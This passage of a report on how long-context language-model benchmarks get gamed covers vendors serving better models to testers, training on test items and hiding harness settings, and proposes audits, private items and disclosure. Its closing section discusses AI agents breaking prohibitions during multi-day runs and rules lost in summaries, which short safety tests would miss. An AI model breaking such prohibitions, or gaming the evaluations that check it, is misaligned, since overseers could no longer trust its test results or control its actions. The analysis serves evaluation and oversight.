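A vendor can evade the rule by moving the tuning into the default, as Intel did with its compiler. Like SPEC's 2026 rules, TPC-H prohibits any "benchmark special" that improves test results but not real-world performance. To identify one, TPC considers whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether it has much use outside the benchmark, and whether customers have bought or used it. TPC decides on the weight of the evidence, without requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

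TPC-H also requires a company to validate a published result again if later patches lower the system's rating by more than 2%. This rule would suit language models well, because a vendor can change a hosted model or its default settings without the customer installing anything.

### A fixed harness run by outsiders

When an outside tester gives every model the same prompts, tools and limits, a vendor cannot compare its own tuned score with a rival's untuned one. Latent Space gives the example of Google, which used a special prompting method when it reported that Gemini 1.0 Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

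HELM Long Context, from Stanford University, is an outside test of this kind. Mai and Attia chose five existing tasks and ran 100 items from each on 11 models with advertised windows of 300,000 to ten million tokens:

- two RULER question-answering tasks, one needing a single passage (SQuAD) and one needing several (HotpotQA)
- multiple-choice questions about novels
- summaries of novels
- OpenAI's public version of MRCR

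The evaluation limited inputs to "128K tokens" but actually counted words, by splitting the text at spaces. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 128,000 words are about 171,000 model tokens. This table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Advertised window | HotpotQA | Questions on novels | MRCR | Mean of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.214 | 0.588 |
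| Palmyra X5 | 1M | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.256 | 0.525 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10M | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.171 | 0.469 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 300K | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.111 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1M | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.170 | 0.395 |

The advertised window did not predict the ranking well. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano have the same window but came first and tenth, and Llama 4 Scout came eighth. The results date from September 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. The best MRCR score was 0.256, whereas GPT-6 Astra now scores close to 100 on an eight-needle version.

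The ranking closely matched HELM's general leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Good general models may also be good with long inputs, or these tasks may mostly measure general ability. A short version of each task would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Mai and Attia tested only one length.

Some of the tasks also have weaknesses. Mai and Attia scored the summaries with a version of ROUGE, which failed to separate a strong model from a weak one in HELMET. Character names in the novels were changed to make recall from training harder, but one sample passage is recognizably from *Jurassic Park* and still contains the company name InGen. With 100 items per task, the mean has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the order of the second- to fifth-place models (0.530 to 0.519) could be due to chance.

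Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers newer models, describes an index of nine evaluations that applies the same prompting approach and scoring criteria to every model. One of them, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. Each task has about 13 criteria on average, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. This scoring measures how often a model gives a complete answer, unlike an average recall score.

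A vendor could still game an outside test by recognizing the tester and serving it a better model. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis runs tests through accounts that don't use its domain name. Co-founder George Cameron described this "mystery shopper policy" to Latent Space and said the labs Artificial Analysis works with know about the policy.

### Private and freshly generated items

If a vendor has never seen the test items, it cannot train a model on the answers. Artificial Analysis uses 657 private office-automation tasks for one part of its index. RULER and LOCA-bench generate new items with a program. MLPerf takes a small step in the same direction by giving submitters the random seeds for its inference tests only a week before results are due.

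When test items are private, outsiders cannot check them for wrong answers or unclear questions. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing a sample, as Artificial Analysis does for its AA-Briefcase test, and by releasing old items when it replaces them. If a model runs only on the vendor's servers, the tester also has to send the questions there, so they are not completely private, though an anonymous account makes them harder to pick out.

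Test questions generated by a program avoid most of this conflict, because anyone can inspect the program but nobody knows the next set of questions. This works only for tasks that a program can both create and mark. Vendors can also still practice the format, as Mehta and colleagues' results on MRCR showed.

### Disclosure of prompts and settings

Full disclosure means publishing the prompts, model version, effort setting, output limit, tools and how earlier history is handled, in enough detail for others to repeat the test. HELM Long Context goes further and publishes every request and response. The output limit alone can greatly change a result, as it did for GPT-5.4 in Jain and Velingker's tests. Artificial Analysis discloses that it limits models without reasoning to 16,384 output tokens and allows reasoning models as many as their developers permit.

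A vendor can disclose a test setting in a place few people will read, as OpenAI did with its footnote about Astra's harness. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require the main text, table or figure to identify any difference in version, division or category between the results it compares. Under an equivalent rule for language models, OpenAI would have had to label the harness in the table itself.

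### Retiring saturated tests

When the best models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, a vendor can advertise an excellent result that doesn't distinguish its model from the other top models. The remedy is to replace the benchmark. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis has replaced three saturated benchmarks.

But a tester can also retire a test that is still useful. Artificial Analysis launched AA-LCR, its long-context test with about 100,000 tokens of input, in August 2025. Its index included the test in version 4.1.1 but not in version 5.0.1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82 to 83 on AA-LCR in Belcak and colleagues' tests, so there was still room to improve. The documents in GDP.pdf average only 46 pages per task, or about 15,000 to 31,000 tokens of text by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. A high score on the current index is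 therefore weaker evidence of how well a model handles inputs of 100,000 tokens than a high score on AA-LCR.

If vendors decide when to retire a test, they can drop one just as their model starts to do badly. Anthropic phased out MRCR after Claude Opus 4.7's score fell, although it published the bad score first. An outside body should decide instead, using criteria it has announced in advance. It should also run the old and new tests on a few of the same models so that their results can be compared. SPEC's *Fair Use Rules* (2026) allow companies to compare historical results through systems tested on both versions, as long as they make clear that the comparison is approximate.

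### Audits in TPC-H and MLPerf

All of these rules depend on someone checking that vendors follow them. TPC-H relies on an independent auditor, while MLPerf relies mainly on competitors. The MLPerf entries in this table describe the 2024 rules of MLCommons, the organization behind the benchmark.

| | TPC-H | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks results before publication | A certified auditor | Every submitter reviews at least one other submission |
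| Conflicts of interest | The auditor may have no financial tie to the vendor or its suppliers beyond the audit fee | Submitters may vote on objections to their own results |
| What becomes public | A full report and the auditor's letter | Results and code, but not the committee's discussions |
| Check on later products | New validation if patches cut the rating by more than 2% | A preview result becomes invalid if the finished product does not match it |

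MLCommons calls its approach a "balance of interests". It reasons that every submitter has rivals on the committee, so no company can easily excuse itself. Those rivals also have the expertise and motivation to find faults. The approach would work less well if all submitters benefited from the same loophole, such as an easy test that made every model look good.

MLPerf also has a procedure for audits. Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, advises the auditor to rerun selected results on the vendor's system and check that they are within 2% of the published figures. The auditor may then ask the vendor to alter the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. The altered model should be much less accurate but run at about the same speed. If its answers stay accurate, the system may be returning stored results.

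A similar check would work for tests on documents. The tester changes a date in one lease and asks the model for that date again. A model that has memorized the test gives the old date instead of reading the new one from the lease.

TPC's *Policies v6.20* describes a demanding qualification process for auditors that includes an exam with a pass mark of 85%, an apprenticeship, an interview and a vote by the members, though TPC can waive some steps for experienced candidates. However, the vendor chooses an auditor from TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly, so an auditor known to be strict might lose business. Allocating auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce the pressure to be lenient.

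The fines are also small. For a major violation, TPC can fine a company $500 to $2,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if it committed a major violation of the rules on public claims in the previous four years. Removing a result or issuing a press release about the violation would probably hurt a large computer company more.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build products on them. The Act's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the format of inputs and outputs and "their maximum size (e.g. context window length, etc.)". No item on the list concerns how well the model performs at that size. A developer can meet the size requirement by stating that its model accepts one million tokens, even if the model fails at most tasks beyond 100,000.

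Annex XI sets out separate technical documentation. In the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm (*Annex XI*), the general description of the model covers its intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats, but not the maximum size of inputs and outputs or the model's performance at that size. The Act thus requires providers to disclose the headline specification to downstream companies but leaves those companies to find out the effective length themselves.

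In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false or unsupported advertising. In April 2025 it filed a complaint against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the tool's model was trained to classify academic writing, although customers mostly used it for marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time, little better than chance.

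The FTC approved a settlement in the case by 3 votes to 0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to August 28, 2025. The FTC prohibits Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and tell eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, which would help buyers of language models too.

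Workado advertised a figure that did not apply to its customers' work, much as a vendor would if it used a needle score to sell a model for contract review. But the order binds only Workado, and the advertised size of a context window is normally accurate. The FTC would probably have a stronger case against a vendor that relied on a needle test alone to claim that its model accurately analyzes million-token documents. Even then, the vendor could dispute what counts as adequate evidence. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing.

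### A specification sheet for an invented model

The rules can fit on one page. Suppose a law firm wants a model to list every early-termination clause in a bundle of contracts. A typical bundle has 200,000 tokens, and the firm handles 600 bundles a month. It is considering two hypothetical models: Heron, which accepts one million tokens, and Wren, which accepts 400,000. The page for Heron follows.

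| Item | Heron |
|---|---|
| Maximum input | 1,000,000 tokens in the API, 200,000 in the chat app |
| Task | List every early-termination clause in a bundle of contracts |
| Scoring | Correct only if the list is complete and contains no other clauses |
| Test items | 400 unpublished bundles at each length |
| Default configuration | Medium effort, one call, no tools, $1.00 for a typical bundle |
| Tuned configuration | High effort, search tool and a second pass, $2.40 for a typical bundle |
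| Effective length at 80% correct | 128K by default, 256K tuned |
| Tester | An outside laboratory, with the model version, date and prompts published |

The same laboratory has tested Wren, which costs $0.80 for a typical bundle. These are the percentages of correct lists.

| Input length | Heron, default | Heron, tuned | Wren, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| 64K | 90 | 95 | 91 |
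| 128K | 83 | 93 | 88 |
| 256K | 61 | 88 | 84 |
| 512K | 42 | 79 | Too long |
| 1M | 23 | 66 | Too long |

If the firm knew only the context windows, it would probably buy Heron. The 256K row gives a cautious estimate for bundles of 200,000 tokens. On that estimate, Heron's default configuration would get 234 of the month's 600 lists wrong and cost $600. Wren would get 96 wrong and cost $480, so it is the better choice for a firm that plans to use default settings.

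Tuning changes the decision again. Tuned Heron would get 72 lists wrong and cost $1,440. Choosing it over Wren would cost the firm $960 more for 24 more correct lists, or $40 each, which is probably less than a lawyer would charge to deal with a missed clause. But the difference of four percentage points is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A firm with 500,000-token bundles could not use Wren unless it split them.

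### Trials on the deployer's own work

The firm can settle the question by running both models in the software it plans to use, on old bundles whose answers its lawyers already know. A trial like this uses the buyer's own work, which no published test can fully match. TPC itself warns customers not to substitute TPC-H for their own tests when they make important purchases.

The size of the trial depends on how small a difference the firm needs to detect. If the true rates are 61% and 84%, 50 bundles per model would usually be enough to show which is better. If they are 84% and 88%, the firm would need about 600 bundles per model for the difference to equal two standard errors. Giving both models the same bundles usually reduces that number.

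Vendors can manipulate trials too. A vendor's engineers may tune the prompts for the trial and then leave, or the vendor may provide a higher service level than the contract includes. The firm should therefore use an ordinary paid account and withhold some bundles from the vendor. It can rerun these after each model update.

### Costs and targets

Testing long inputs is expensive. A full set of RULER items at one million tokens, with 500 items for each of 13 tasks, would contain 6.5 billion input tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million, this would cost $65,000, not counting output. Also testing at 500,000 tokens, 250,000 tokens and so on would less than double the cost. With 50 items per task instead of 500, the one-million-token test would cost $6,500, and an average score near 85 would have a standard error of only about 1.4 points.

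A large vendor can easily afford to publish scores by length, so cost is a poor excuse for not doing so. Cost is a real obstacle for outsiders, however. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the expense of testing reasoning models is making it difficult for startups and academic labs to test them. Agent tests can cost far more. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra cost about $358,500 in total. Administrative fees matter much less, since TPC charges between $500 and $2,500 to file a result.

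Vendors could pay outsiders to run the tests, but those testers would have the same conflict of interest as TPC's auditors. Publishing the prompts and responses helps because a rival can then challenge an inflated score.

Another objection is that any threshold will become a target. If buyers start asking for 80% on a task at 256K tokens, vendors will train for that task at that length. Cameron told Latent Space that scores on a closely watched test can rise without the models improving in general. Scores reported at every length are harder to manipulate than a single effective length because a vendor gains less from just passing a threshold. Changing the tasks regularly also helps, although it makes results from different years harder to compare.

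### Agents that run longer than their tests

The problem is harder for safety evaluators when their tests covered only one or two context windows but a deployer lets the agent work for days, through dozens of them. They most need the rules that require scores at every length and full disclosure of the harness.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a prohibition in each context window. If the chances are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in 50 windows is

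1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

A test that covers only one context window would make the agent look fairly safe. The true risk could be higher still, because the violation rate may rise during a run. In Salle and colleagues' tests, later summaries left out more of the rules than the first did. Evaluators should report violations by the number of compactions and treat any run longer than their longest test as untested.

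Evaluations should also report rule violations separately from task success. Artificial Analysis gives an agent no credit for an office-automation task if it breaks a guardrail, which removes the reward for succeeding by forbidden means. But an agent that gets nothing done also scores zero, so the average score does not show how often agents broke the rules.

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators may have only a few. If they see no violations in 30 runs, the true violation rate could still be almost 10% per run, at 95% confidence. If they see none in 300 runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Generated environments like those in LOCA-bench can provide long tasks without anyone writing each one by hand, and evaluators can add prohibitions and opportunities to violate them.

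A new compaction prompt could remove a prohibition that the old one preserved, so evaluators should test the version of the harness that the deployer will use and repeat the long tests whenever its handling of history changes. If evaluators cannot test runs as long as the planned deployment, the deployer can stop the agent at the longest tested length and have a person check its work before starting a new run with the original instructions.
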